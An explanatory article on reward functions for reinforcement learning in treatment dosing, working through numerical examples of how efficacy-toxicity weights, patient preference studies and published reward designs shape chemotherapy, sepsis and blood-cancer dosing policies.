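# Personalised reward functions in healthcare reinforcement learning and the trade-off between efficacy and toxicity

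## What does a reward function do in a treatment problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical rewards that follow them. In healthcare, the program decides which drug to give, how much to give, and when to change or stop treatment. It learns from patient records or simulated patients, without a list of correct treatments to copy. A reward function assigns a number to each patient state or treatment step, and the program searches for the treatment strategy with the largest total reward.

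The reward function expresses the aim of treatment mathematically. That aim often has two conflicting parts. A larger dose of a cancer drug, for example, kills more of the tumour but also does more damage to the rest of the body. A reward function that covers both effects has to specify how much extra damage is acceptable for a given reduction in the tumour.

### Chemotherapy in monthly cycles

*Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) simulates 1,000 patients who each receive a dose of one drug every month for six months.

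The *state* is the description of the patient at the moment of decision. Here it consists of two numbers, tumour size and toxicity, where higher toxicity means a sicker patient. The *action* is the dose, from 0 to 1, with 1 the highest acceptable dose. The *transition* is the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state. Nobody knows this rule for a real patient, but a simulation needs one, and Zhao and colleagues chose these equations:

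next toxicity = toxicity + 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

next tumour size = tumour size + 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

The two middle terms use the starting values of tumour size and toxicity whenever the current values are lower. Doses above 0.5 push tumour size down and toxicity up, and doses below 0.5 do the reverse. The equations do not describe a particular cancer.

The *reward* depends on how the patient changes over each month. Shrinking the tumour by 0.5 or more adds 5 points, growth of 0.5 or more subtracts 5, and eliminating the tumour adds 15. A fall of 0.5 in toxicity adds 5 points, and a rise of 0.5 subtracts 5. Death subtracts 60 points and becomes more likely as tumour size or toxicity rises.

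A *policy* is a rule that maps the patient's current condition and history to a dose, such as "full dose while any tumour remains". To compare policies, the learner adds up the rewards of the whole course:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward five months away counts 59% as much as an immediate one. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1, so a cure in month six counts as much as a cure in month one.

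Take a patient who starts with tumour size 1 and toxicity 0.5, gets the full dose for three months and survives them. The equations give this course:

| Month | Tumour size | Toxicity | Tumour reward | Toxicity reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 0.475 | 0.5 → 1.2 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.475 → 0.055 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 0.055 → 0 | 1.9 → 2.6 | +15 | −5 | +10 |

In month two, the full dose has a lower immediate reward than the half dose (−5 versus 0), but only the full dose shrinks the tumour enough for one more cycle to remove it. If these are the only two doses available and rewards are counted only through month three, the full dose in month two is worth −5 + 10 = 5 and the half dose is worth 0.

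Those two totals are values of the *Q-function*: the expected sum of future rewards if a given treatment is chosen now and the policy is followed afterwards. (A full calculation would also subtract 60 points times the chance of death.) Anyone who has the right Q-function has the best policy too, since it is enough to pick the dose with the highest value in each state. *Q-learning* estimates the function from experience, without any knowledge of the transition equations. After each observed step from state s, through action a and reward r, to a new state s′, it corrects its old estimate:

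Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for the full dose in month two starts at 0, the current value of month three is 10, and α is 0.5. One observation moves the estimate to 2.5, a second to 3.75, and further ones bring it towards 5. This works in general only if every combination of state and action keeps appearing in the data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) states this condition for the simplest version of the method, but medical data rarely meet it.

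### Dynamic treatment regimes and learning from records

Statisticians study the same problem under the name *dynamic treatment regimes*. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines such a regime as a sequence of decision rules, one per decision point. Each rule takes in all measurements and treatments so far and returns a treatment.

Their worked example has 500 simulated people, two decision points, one measurement before each decision and one final outcome. They work backward, first regressing the final outcome on the history and the second treatment. The resulting rule for the second decision is to treat if the measurement is below 312. They then replace each person's outcome with the outcome the regression predicts under that rule and fit a second regression to the first stage. The rule for the first decision is to treat if the measurement is below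 204. Zhao and colleagues use the same backward procedure for six months of chemotherapy, with more flexible regressions.

A regime like this tailors the treatment to each patient but has the same aim for everyone. Wang and Tom call a regime optimal if it would give the best average outcome when the whole population followed it. Everyone's outcome is measured on the same scale, even though patients may weigh the parts of that outcome differently.

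In games and robotics, programs learn by trying things and failing, often millions of times. That is out of the question with chemotherapy. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is *offline*, meaning that the program learns from recorded treatment data without trying new actions on patients, and Zhao's 2026 review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives the plain reason that unsafe exploration is unacceptable. (The exceptions are mostly phone apps that vary their reminders and activity suggestions, where a bad guess does little harm.)

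Learning from records relies on assumptions that a randomised trial would satisfy by design. Wang and Tom list four, two of which cause most of the problems. *Positivity* requires that every admissible treatment had some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient. If doctors never gave the full dose to frail patients, the records contain no evidence of how it would affect them. *Sequential randomisation* requires that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they were going to fare. This fails when a doctor lowers the dose because the patient looks unwell in a way that nobody recorded, since the data then link the low dose to bad outcomes it did not cause.

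Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis study in which gaps of this kind, combined with the reward, produced a strange policy. Sepsis is organ failure brought on by infection, and the reward subtracted points for high or rising scores on a standard scale of organ failure. The learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. The explanation given in the study was that the dataset held few severe cases. Critics gave a more specific explanation, that doctors had treated the severe cases aggressively and those cases scored badly because the patients were so ill to begin with. The data included no severely ill patients who went untreated, so it couldn't show that they would have done worse.

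Simulated patients avoid the gaps because a program can try any dose on them, but the results are only as good as the equations. One difficulty is that nobody can measure a particular patient's tumour-growth parameters with much confidence. In *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021) addressed this by training a program on average parameters and giving it periodic readings of bone marrow density. Its schedules held up better than those of classical control methods when the parameters shifted, though this shows robustness to wrong parameters only within one tumour model. Whether a policy learned from simulations or records would help real patients is a separate problem, which for records is called off-policy evaluation.

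### Efficacy and toxicity in one number

Clinicians use "efficacy" and "toxicity" more precisely than people do in everyday speech. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *efficacy* defines the term as the ability of an intervention to produce the desired beneficial effect. A clinical-guideline glossary, in its entry *Efficacy*, adds that the benefit must arise under ideal conditions, as in a trial restricted to participants who fully cooperate. Hospital records come from ordinary practice, with missed doses and delays, so a benefit estimated from them is not quite efficacy in this strict sense. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly ignore the distinction and use the word for any measured benefit.

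Toxicity is the harm a treatment does. Cancer trials record this harm as adverse events. The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v5.0* (2017) applies that term to unfavourable and unintended signs, symptoms and diseases, including abnormal laboratory findings. A low blood count can therefore be a toxicity before the patient feels anything. This is useful for a reward function because laboratories measure blood counts regularly. The current edition, *CTCAE v6.0* (2025), provides a severity scale for each type of event. According to the medical encyclopedia Altmeyers, grade 4 means life-threatening consequences and grade 5 means death.

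A learner that maximises a sum needs one number per step, and efficacy and toxicity are two. The usual solution is *scalarisation*, the combination of several outcomes into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

reward = w × efficacy − (1 − w) × toxicity

The efficacy-toxicity weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5, one unit of benefit offsets one unit of harm, and at w = 0.8 it offsets four. Suppose a full dose scores 0.6 on efficacy and 0.5 on toxicity, and a half dose scores 0.3 and 0.1. With w = 0.5, the half dose has the higher reward, 0.10 against 0.05. Raising w to 0.7 favours the full dose, 0.27 against 0.18. The preferred dose switches at about w = 0.57, even though the drug and the patient's biology stay the same.

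The meaning of the weight also depends on the scales. If an analyst records toxicity from 0 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1, the same w makes harm count five times as much. Weights can also be implicit. Zhao and colleagues have no w in their simulation, but they assign points that give half a unit of tumour shrinkage the same weight as half a unit of toxicity, and one death the same weight as four cures.

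Rewards that set benefit against harm, openly or not, appear in most areas where doctors adjust treatment over time:

- For cancer drugs, *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* describes rewards for tumour response and penalties for toxicity, and newer work such as *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation* still trains on emulated tumours.
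- In radiotherapy, *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation* reports a reward that balances the probability of controlling the tumour against the probability of complications in normal tissue.
- In sepsis, the actions are doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the reward is usually survival, organ function or a mixture.
- Insulin dosing, which *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* counts among the multistep treatments that suit the method, sets high blood sugar against dangerously low blood sugar.
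- In anaemia, one of the conditions in the survey by Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the drugs stimulate red-cell production and the quantity to control is haemoglobin.
- In psychiatry, researchers have proposed Q-learning for chronic disorders in which patients go through a series of treatments, and the harms to weigh are side effects.

### Rewards at each step and rewards at the end

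A reward can be given after every treatment step, based on tumour size or blood counts, or only once, when the outcome is known. Survival is the obvious final reward. Riachi and colleagues cite sepsis work that gives +100 if the patient lives, −100 if the patient dies, and nothing before that. Such a reward is attractive because it measures what patients and doctors most want, without relying on a proxy that might mislead.

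An end-only reward is also very hard to learn from. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, use sepsis records that run from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it in one-hour steps, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose at each step. Each patient's record therefore contains up to 72 decisions, but an end-only reward gives one number for all of them. A patient who dies may have received 70 sensible doses and two bad ones, and the −100 applies to the whole course. Working out which decisions led to the result is called the *credit assignment problem*.

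In the Q-learning update, an end-only reward makes r zero at every step but the last, so the first pass through a patient's record, in order of time, can correct only the value of the final decision. Each further pass carries the correction back one more step. Fitting backwards from the end, as Zhao and colleagues do, removes this delay but adds no information. Each patient still contributes one outcome, much of which depends on age, other illnesses and luck, so it takes a great many patients to detect the effect of one dose. An end reward based only on survival also leaves out length of stay and cost, which Riachi and colleagues mention, as well as non-fatal toxicity.

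The designer of a reward function must also choose when to measure the outcome. Xu and colleagues score survival at discharge from intensive care instead of at 90 days. They argue that a program should be judged only on what it controls, and that a death 60 days after discharge may have little to do with the doses. This is reasonable for learning, but the reward then excludes harms from the treatment that appear after discharge.

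Step rewards bring the information forward. Their weakness is that a better blood test is not the same as a better outcome, and a program that maximises the test may do so at the patient's expense. One mathematical result limits this risk. Let Φ(s) be any score of how well the patient is doing, for instance minus the estimated risk of death, and add to each step the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

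With γ = 1, a fall in risk from 40% to 25% immediately adds 0.15 to the reward, and a later rise back to 40% subtracts 0.15. Over the whole course of treatment, the intermediate scores cancel and only the first and last remain. A policy therefore can't gain extra reward by letting the risk rise and fall along the way, and the best policy under the original reward stays the best. This is called potential-based reward shaping. Riachi and colleagues observe that several well-known sepsis studies added step rewards that do not have this form, so those rewards could change the policy as well as speed up learning.

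For sepsis that counts as a flaw, at least if survival is the whole aim. In chemotherapy, months of nausea and infection count against a treatment even when survival is the same, so a toxicity term should be able to change which policy is best. Xu and colleagues take a similar view of intensive care. They argue that the guarantee assumes mortality already defines ideal treatment, and that a program optimising survival alone may achieve it through needlessly aggressive interventions. Their reward keeps the difference in Φ for the patient's physiological stability and subtracts a separate penalty for the intensity of treatment, multiplied by a number λ. Like w, λ sets how much benefit is needed to offset a given amount of harm.

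## Why do some treatment decisions need a patient-specific reward?

Xu and colleagues' intensive-care reward uses the same multiplier λ for every patient, and Zhao and colleagues award the same points for shrinking any patient's tumour. A policy learned from a shared reward can still tailor the dose to each patient's condition. That is enough for many differences between patients, but not when they disagree about how much harm a given benefit is worth.

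### Response, targets and values

Patients respond differently to the same drug. Some clear it from the blood faster than others, so the same dose helps and harms them to different degrees. This is a difference in the transition function, which describes how a patient's state changes after a dose, and it doesn't require a new reward. Eastman and colleagues tested their chemotherapy program on 200 virtual patients with different parameters and scored them all with the same formula. It counts the bone marrow cells a patient keeps and subtracts a penalty of (b/2)(1 − dose)² for withholding the drug. Here b acts as an efficacy-toxicity weight, with a large b favouring the full dose even if it ruins the marrow and a small b protecting the marrow. The program still gave patients different doses because their marrow readings differed.

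Patients also differ in their clinical targets, meaning what the doctor aims for and how severe a side effect the body can tolerate. A doctor may accept higher blood sugar in a frail 85-year-old who lives alone, because a dangerous low might go unnoticed. One reward formula can cover these differences if the target depends on the patient's state. Let x be the measured blood sugar and m(z) the target for a patient with characteristics z, such as age and frailty. The reward −(x − m(z))² then adjusts the target to each patient's characteristics, and anyone who has the chart can compute the reward.

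Patients also differ in what they value. Two people with the same age, tumour and blood counts may disagree about whether three more months of life are worth the nausea, and neither is mistaken. A clinician can't tell from their charts which dose each should get, so the weight w itself has to vary from person to person.

A rough test of whether a decision needs a patient-specific reward is whether there could be a good reason to give different doses to two patients with identical bodies and records. If there could, the reason lies in what the patients want. The test helps with the word "tolerance", which can mean how sensitive a patient's body is to a drug or how much the patient minds the side effects. A violinist's nerves may be no more sensitive to a drug than anyone else's, but numb fingers matter more to her. That is a difference in values, even if her doctor writes "tolerates neuropathy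 poorly" in the notes.

### One drug at three doses

Suppose a drug comes in three doses, with the probabilities of response and of severe toxicity shown below. The reward is w × response − (1 − w) × toxicity.

| Dose | Response | Severe toxicity | Reward | At w = 0.3 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35w − 0.05 | **0.055** | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70w − 0.20 | 0.01 | **0.15** | 0.36 |
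| High | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05w − 0.45 | −0.135 | 0.075 | **0.39** |

Going from the low dose to the middle dose adds 0.20 to the chance of response and 0.15 to the chance of severe toxicity. The change is worthwhile when 0.20w exceeds 0.15(1 − w), which happens above w = 0.43. Going from middle to high adds only 0.10 to response and a further 0.25 to toxicity, and is worthwhile above w = 0.71. So the best dose is low for w below 0.43, middle from 0.43 to 0.71, and high above that. For any two neighbouring doses the switching point is

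w* = extra toxicity / (extra toxicity + extra response)

The high dose suits only patients who value one response at least two and a half times as much as avoiding one episode of severe toxicity.

The same table shows why a patient who responds differently to the drug does not need a new weight. For a patient at w = 0.5 whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, the chances of severe toxicity might be 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. The three rewards become 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, and the best dose drops from middle to low. Only the probabilities have changed, not the patient's priorities, and a kidney test would have revealed the higher risk in advance.

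Personal weights don't matter if one option is better on both outcomes. If a new formulation had a response probability of 0.62 and a toxicity probability of 0.04, it would be the best option at every w. In a treatment that runs for months, the option has to be better over the whole course, because a dose that looks better on both outcomes in month one may lead to resistance by month four. Personal weights also don't matter when everyone's w falls in the same interval. If every patient's w were between 0.45 and 0.70, all of them should get the middle dose and nobody would need to ask. For the same reason, a doctor who does need to ask can often use a rough answer, since it only has to show whether the patient's w is below 0.43, between 0.43 and 0.71, or above 0.71.

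### One reward over a larger state

There is a formal objection to all this. A patient's priorities are a fact about the patient, so they can go into the state along with tumour size and blood counts. Write the enlarged state as (s, w), and let f and g be the expected efficacy and toxicity of dose a in state s. Then

R((s, w), a) = w × f(s, a) − (1 − w) × g(s, a)

is a single reward function for everybody. The policy takes in w like any other patient characteristic, and Q-learning works as before. On this view a "patient-specific reward" is just an ordinary reward with a fuller description of the patient.

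The objection is formally right, but the practical problem remains because medical records contain blood counts and not w. The reward is linear in w, so if the weights are unrelated to how patients respond, averaging over patients gives the reward at the average weight. A learner that doesn't observe w therefore treats every patient as having that weight. If half the patients in the three-dose example have w = 0.3 and half have w = 0.8, the average is 0.55, and the middle dose is best at that weight. But the first group would do best on the low dose (a reward of 0.055 instead of 0.01) and the second on the high dose (0.39 instead of 0.36).

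Adding a questionnaire to the patient's history doesn't fully reveal what the patient prefers. In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) consider chronic low back pain, where one patient may care most about pain and another about being able to move around. They include patients' answers in the history but treat the preference behind the answers as unobserved, so they have to estimate it. Their theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one by a sum of errors, including the error in the estimated preference. More data on how patients respond to treatment would not shrink that error. They also have to assume that the answers capture any influence of the preference on which treatment the patient got and on how the patient then fared.

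### How far apart are patients?

In *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) found that patients differ widely in how they weigh longer survival against toxicity. An average weighting would therefore misrepresent many of them. The study interviewed 81 people who had already had chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Each was asked to imagine being a patient with roughly four months to live and to say whether they would accept chemotherapy for one more week of life. If they said no, the interviewer offered one month, then three, and so on up to 24 months.

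Five patients (6%) would accept the treatment with severe side effects, including a 1% chance of dying from it, for one more week of life, while nine (11%) would refuse it even for 24 more months. The median threshold was 9 months, compared with 4.5 months when the side effects were mild. One patient who would accept it for a week reasoned that somebody might discover a cure in that time. A woman who would refuse it even for two years said that she had lived a full life and wanted nothing to spoil the time she had left.

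These thresholds can be converted into a weight w on benefit and 1 − w on harm. If one course of severe side effects counts as one unit of harm and benefit is measured in months of life, a patient who is indifferent at m months has w × m = 1 − w, so w = 1/(1 + m). The median patient has a weight of 0.10. Patients who would accept the side effects for one extra week of life have a weight of at least 0.81, and those who would refuse them even for 24 extra months have a weight of less than 0.04. These weights can't be compared with the 0.43 and 0.71 in the three-dose example, which uses a different scale. The exchange rate between survival and side effects varied more than a hundredfold among people who had the same disease and had been through the same kind of treatment.

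A little of this variation could have been predicted from patients' charts. Older patients tended to demand more benefit, as did those who remembered a poor quality of life during chemotherapy. Some of the variation may also come from the method, and Silvestri and colleagues concede that asking differently could have given different numbers. But the answers were coherent, in that no patient would accept severe side effects for less extra life than they required for mild ones. A different interview seems unlikely to turn a hundredfold range into a narrow one.

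The interviews also showed that many patients value symptom relief, which a reward based on survival or tumour size would leave out. Only 22% chose chemotherapy over supportive care for three more months of life, but 68% would take it if it substantially relieved their symptoms without prolonging life.

Researchers now mostly use *discrete choice experiments*. Respondents see pairs of hypothetical treatments that differ in several features and pick one from each pair. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature influenced their choices. In *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects*, Bullen, Ryan and colleagues (2024) designed one for metastatic breast cancer, with features including the severity of fatigue, nausea and diarrhoea.

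Many of these experiments report an average. *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer* reports that patients in Japan would, on average, accept a 40% risk of serious side effects for a second disease-free year, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 50%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it can be narrow even if patients disagree widely. Patients would accept much less risk for a third disease-free year, so a reward that values every extra year equally would misstate even the average patient's wishes. In *Patient willingness to pay and preference for cervical cancer treatments*, an experiment in Xinjiang, the researchers tried a model that lets weights vary between patients, but the sample was too small for it to work reliably. They instead used a model that estimates a single set of weights for everyone, so the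 resulting average is not evidence that patients agree.

With enough data, differences in patients' preferences do appear. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* asked people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, about CAR-T, a treatment that re-engineers the patient's own immune cells. The best-fitting model sorted the patients into three groups. One group, 65% of the sample, would accept risk in return for a longer time to relapse or less disruption of daily life. Across the whole sample, 51% chose the treatment with the lower chance of death in at least six of eight questions, and ten patients did so in all eight. Those ten seem to have avoided the higher risk of death outright rather than weighing it against the benefits, at least within the range the questions covered.

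### Patients and their doctors

Researchers have compared doctors' and patients' views of treatment since at least 1990, when Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues gave questionnaires to patients with cancer, a matched control group, cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses (*Attitudes to chemotherapy*, 1990). Later studies have found doctors more cautious than patients in some cases and bolder in others, so no fixed correction would turn a doctor's weight into a patient's.

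The systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* includes a questionnaire by Weiss that offered a choice between 19 months of life with a 36% risk of severe side effects and 9 months with a 15% risk. Physicians chose the longer, harsher option more often than patients did (70% vs 45%). In another questionnaire in the review, by Vaz-Luis, more patients than physicians (42% vs 18%) said six months of chemotherapy would be worthwhile for one extra month of survival, but fewer (79% vs 86%) said so for six extra months.

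The reversal occurs because patients' thresholds vary more than physicians' do. Between one month and six, the share of physicians in favour rises by 68 percentage points and the share of patients by 37. Most physicians therefore have a threshold in that range, whereas more of the patients have one below or above it. Adjusting the physicians' average would not reproduce the spread among patients.

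The gap also depends on the side effect. *Preferences of patients and physicians in the United States* is a discrete choice experiment on follicular lymphoma that had returned or resisted treatment. It estimates how many months of progression-free survival, the time before the disease gets worse, each group would give up on average for a lower risk:

| Reduction in risk | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
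| Abnormal laboratory results that need intervention, 100% to 50% | 9.9 months | 4.0 months |
| Cytokine release syndrome (a dangerous immune overreaction), very high to none | 5.6 months | 10.4 months |
| Diarrhoea, 50% to 15% | 6.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Severe infection, 25% to none | 2.6 months | 5.2 months |

Physicians gave the immune reaction and infections about twice as much weight as patients did, while patients gave laboratory abnormalities more than twice as much weight as physicians did. This may be because physicians have seen what a severe infection does, while patients know what it is like to keep returning to hospital to have their blood values corrected. If so, part of the gap comes from differences in knowledge rather than values, and a patient who learned more about infections might give them more weight.

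In every study of this kind, people's choices reflect what they believe as well as what they want. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer*, a review, found that patients tended to overestimate the benefit of chemotherapy. In one of the studies it covered, only a third recognised that their chemotherapy had no chance of curing them. If someone accepts severe side effects in the hope of a cure, that choice doesn't show a high w for three extra months, and an analyst who reads it that way will set the weight too high.

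### When priorities change

The weights a patient gives to efficacy and toxicity before treatment may change during it. The colorectal review reports that patients often changed their views on how they wanted to receive chemotherapy after experiencing it. All the patients in Silvestri's study had accepted chemotherapy, yet fewer than a quarter would choose it for its likely benefit. Some may not have known there was an alternative, since only about a quarter recalled a doctor discussing supportive care. Others may have changed their minds after being treated.

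A patient's priorities can also change with their circumstances. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) describes a student with epilepsy who attends college in a city. Drugs that prevent seizures can also cause drowsiness and poor concentration. The student might accept more seizures, and give up driving, to keep a clear head for exams. After a move to the suburbs, where life without a car is hard, the same person might want the stronger treatment, even though neither the drug's effects nor the student's brain has changed.

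In the formula, the constant w becomes w_t, the weight for stage t of treatment. The designer then has to decide what a changed answer means. Zhong and Wang let the preference evolve and weight each stage's efficacy and toxicity by the preference at that stage. Zitovsky and colleagues assume one underlying preference, which repeated questionnaires measure with increasing accuracy. If a patient answers differently in month six, the answer can count as a change in preference under the first method, whereas under the second it refines the estimate of a preference that has stayed the same. The second interpretation suits a patient who misunderstood the question in month one, but it would be wrong for the student, whose preference changed.

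### The ethical case and the replies to it

Ethicists have raised the same issue. Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* responds to an argument against Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. According to the argument, the program ranked treatments by survival alone, whatever the patient wanted. The ranking also obscured the need for a value judgement, so doctor and patient might mistake the top-ranked treatment for the correct answer. In the terms used here, such a program has w = 1 built in, and would recommend the high dose of the three above to every patient.

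The same argument applies to diagnosis. Suppose a screening program estimates that a woman has a 10% probability of breast cancer. If a missed cancer is c times as bad for her as a needless biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + c). At 10%, she should therefore have the biopsy if c = 19, where the threshold is 5%, but not if c = 4, where it is 20%. A developer who builds in a single threshold chooses the same value of c for every woman screened.

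Di Nucci replies that machine learning is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of each patient's values. This concedes most of the argument, since it accepts that the program should take account of them. He also replies that Watson advises by supplying evidence, while the doctor and patient decide together, and that human doctors have always brought their own rankings to the conversation.

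This second reply is stronger if the program lists the chances of response and toxicity for each dose, because patients can then apply their own weights and the output is only advice. If the program shows only a recommended dose, that recommendation already includes a weighting of response against toxicity. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it values today's dose on the assumption that the patient will follow the policy afterwards. In the six-month chemotherapy example, the full dose in month two was worthwhile only if another followed in month three. A patient who intends to stop after month two would bear the toxicity without the cure, and nobody could tell this from the month-two recommendation alone.

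Di Nucci ends by worrying that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is a fair objection to a program that reports only a single blended score. But a program can show the probabilities and w separately, since the probabilities are medical estimates made before w is applied. A doctor can then check the estimates, and the value judgement is arguably more visible than in ordinary practice.

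Whether such a program would respect patients' wishes is partly an empirical question. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose judging it by *value-congruence*, the match between what patients care about and the treatment they end up with, which researchers use to judge patient decision aids. They collected no data with this measure. A real test would need a measure of the patient's values other than the questionnaire that set w, because otherwise it would check the program against its own input. The test would also be of little use for patients who have no settled view or would rather not be asked. Someone has to choose a default weight for the program to use for these patients.

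## Who sets the weights between efficacy and toxicity, and on what basis?

In most published work, the research team picks one set of weights and applies it to every patient. Few teams state the rate of exchange between benefit and harm that their weights imply. They publish a formula with values such as −60 for a death or 10 for a good blood count, and leave readers to work out the rate. The calculation is usually short and gives a figure that a doctor or patient can disagree with.

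### Points for death, cure and shrinkage

Zhao and colleagues, who worked in a department of biostatistics, set the points in the simulated cancer trial. They gave −60 for death, 15 for a cure, 5 for a fall of at least 0.5 in tumour size or toxicity, and −5 for a rise of at least 0.5 in either. If a patient dies, only the −60 counts for that month.

These points imply a highest acceptable risk of death. Take a patient who can stay as they are, for a score of 0, or accept a dose that kills them this month with probability p and otherwise cures them. The dose is worthwhile when

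15(1 − p) − 60p > 0

which holds for p below 20%. If the dose also raises toxicity by 0.5, the limit falls to 14%. For a dose that only shrinks the tumour by 0.5 and adds no toxicity, the limit is just under 8%. (All three figures count a single month and ignore what comes later.) Someone with four months to live might well accept more than a 20% risk for a cure, and someone with a slow-growing tumour might accept much less. Under this reward the limit is the same for both.

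Zhao and colleagues explain the −60 for death by noting that overall survival is the main outcome in most phase III trials, the large trials that test whether a treatment works. They describe the 15 as a relatively high bonus for a cure. These reasons support the order of the numbers but not their size. A penalty of −30 or −200 would also make death the worst outcome, but the acceptable risk of death for a cure would be 33% or 7%. Zhao and colleagues concede that they don't know how other numbers would change the policy. The choice seems to matter. In a similar simulation, Xu, Kamra and Liu's *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports 19% survival with a multi-part reward set by hand, against 27% with a plain +1 for survival and −1 for death.

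Scoring changes in toxicity instead of its level involves a less visible judgement. If toxicity rises by 0.5 in month one and falls by 0.5 in month five, the rewards of −5 and +5 cancel because the discount factor is 1. The months of illness in between reduce the total reward only by raising the risk of death, though a patient who spent them in bed would probably score them differently.

Zhao and colleagues weighed toxicity against tumour size again in the simulated biology and in the final comparison. In the simulation, they gave the two equal coefficients, so both raise the risk of death equally. They then compared the learned policy with ten constant doses by adding average toxicity to average tumour size after six months. The learned policy scored 3.27 and the best constant dose 3.87, where lower is better. If toxicity counted double, the lowest constant dose would score best, with 3.92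 against 4.55 for the learned policy. The survival result is more robust because it doesn't depend on how that sum is weighted. Under the learned policy, 44% of patients survived, compared with 38% under the best constant dose and 24% under the lowest.

### Blood counts in givinostat treatment

Polycythemia vera is a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many red cells, white cells and platelets. Givinostat, a drug in clinical development, lowers all three, but a high dose can lower platelets and white cells too far. In *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (2025), De Carlo, Tosca and Magni trained a program on simulated patients to choose the dose for each 28-day cycle.

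In this problem efficacy and toxicity are opposite ends of the same scale. Platelets above 400 billion per litre mean that the drug isn't working well enough, and platelets below 150 mean toxicity. For white cells the target range is 4 to 10. The third measure is haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy, and it has only an upper limit of 45%. For each of the three measures, the reward adds

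10 × level at the end of the cycle + 7 × share of days in range + 5 × trend

Each term runs from 0 to 1, so one measure can contribute up to 22 points and a perfect cycle scores 66. If platelets are below 75 or white cells below 3 at the end of the cycle, the whole cycle scores 0.

De Carlo and colleagues assign weights of 10, 7 and 5 to three measures of a patient's blood count. They give the largest weight to the platelet level at the end of the cycle because doctors use that reading to adjust the dose. Moving platelets from the upper edge of the range to the middle by then raises that term from 0.5 to 1 and adds 5 points, the same as spending 20 more of the 28 days in range. They give the share of days in range a smaller weight because it matters less directly to the doctor's decision.

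This reason is based on what doctors look at, which is the end-of-cycle reading because that is when they have one. A simulator has a count for every day, and the patient lives with the effects throughout the cycle. De Carlo and colleagues describe the reward as manually designed, but they also give no reason for choosing 10 and 7 over, say, 10 and 2, or for weighting platelets, white cells and haematocrit equally.

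The shape of the first term and the zero for severe toxicity set the trade-off between benefit and harm. Platelets at 150, the edge of toxicity, and at 400, the edge of treatment failure, both score 0.5 on the first term, so the two are treated as equally bad. Severe toxicity can remove 66 points, while a measure that stays too high all month can remove at most 22. One cycle with severe toxicity can therefore lose as many points as three cycles in which one measure earns nothing and the other two are perfect.

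The zero also makes the reward drop abruptly. With white cells and haematocrit perfect, a patient with platelets of 76 scores at least 44, while the same patient at 74 scores 0. All lower counts also score 0, so a patient at 20 gets the same score as one at 74, despite being in far more danger.

In the simulations, a separate program for each patient brought all three measures into range in 93% of test patients, compared with 77% for a single program for the whole population and 83% for the existing clinical protocol. The separate programs also avoided severe toxicity completely. Each one learned how its patient's blood responds, but they all used the same weights of 10, 7 and 5.

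### Cells and probabilities in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy divides the total radiation dose into small doses called fractions. *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation* says that rewards are notably hard to design here because the treatment has several objectives. One program it reviews, by Jalalimanesh, chooses between 2.5, 3 and 3.5 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) per fraction.

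A simulation that tracks individual cells makes it possible to score the treatment in cells. Let one healthy cell killed count as much as five cancer cells:

reward = cancer cells killed − 5 × healthy cells killed

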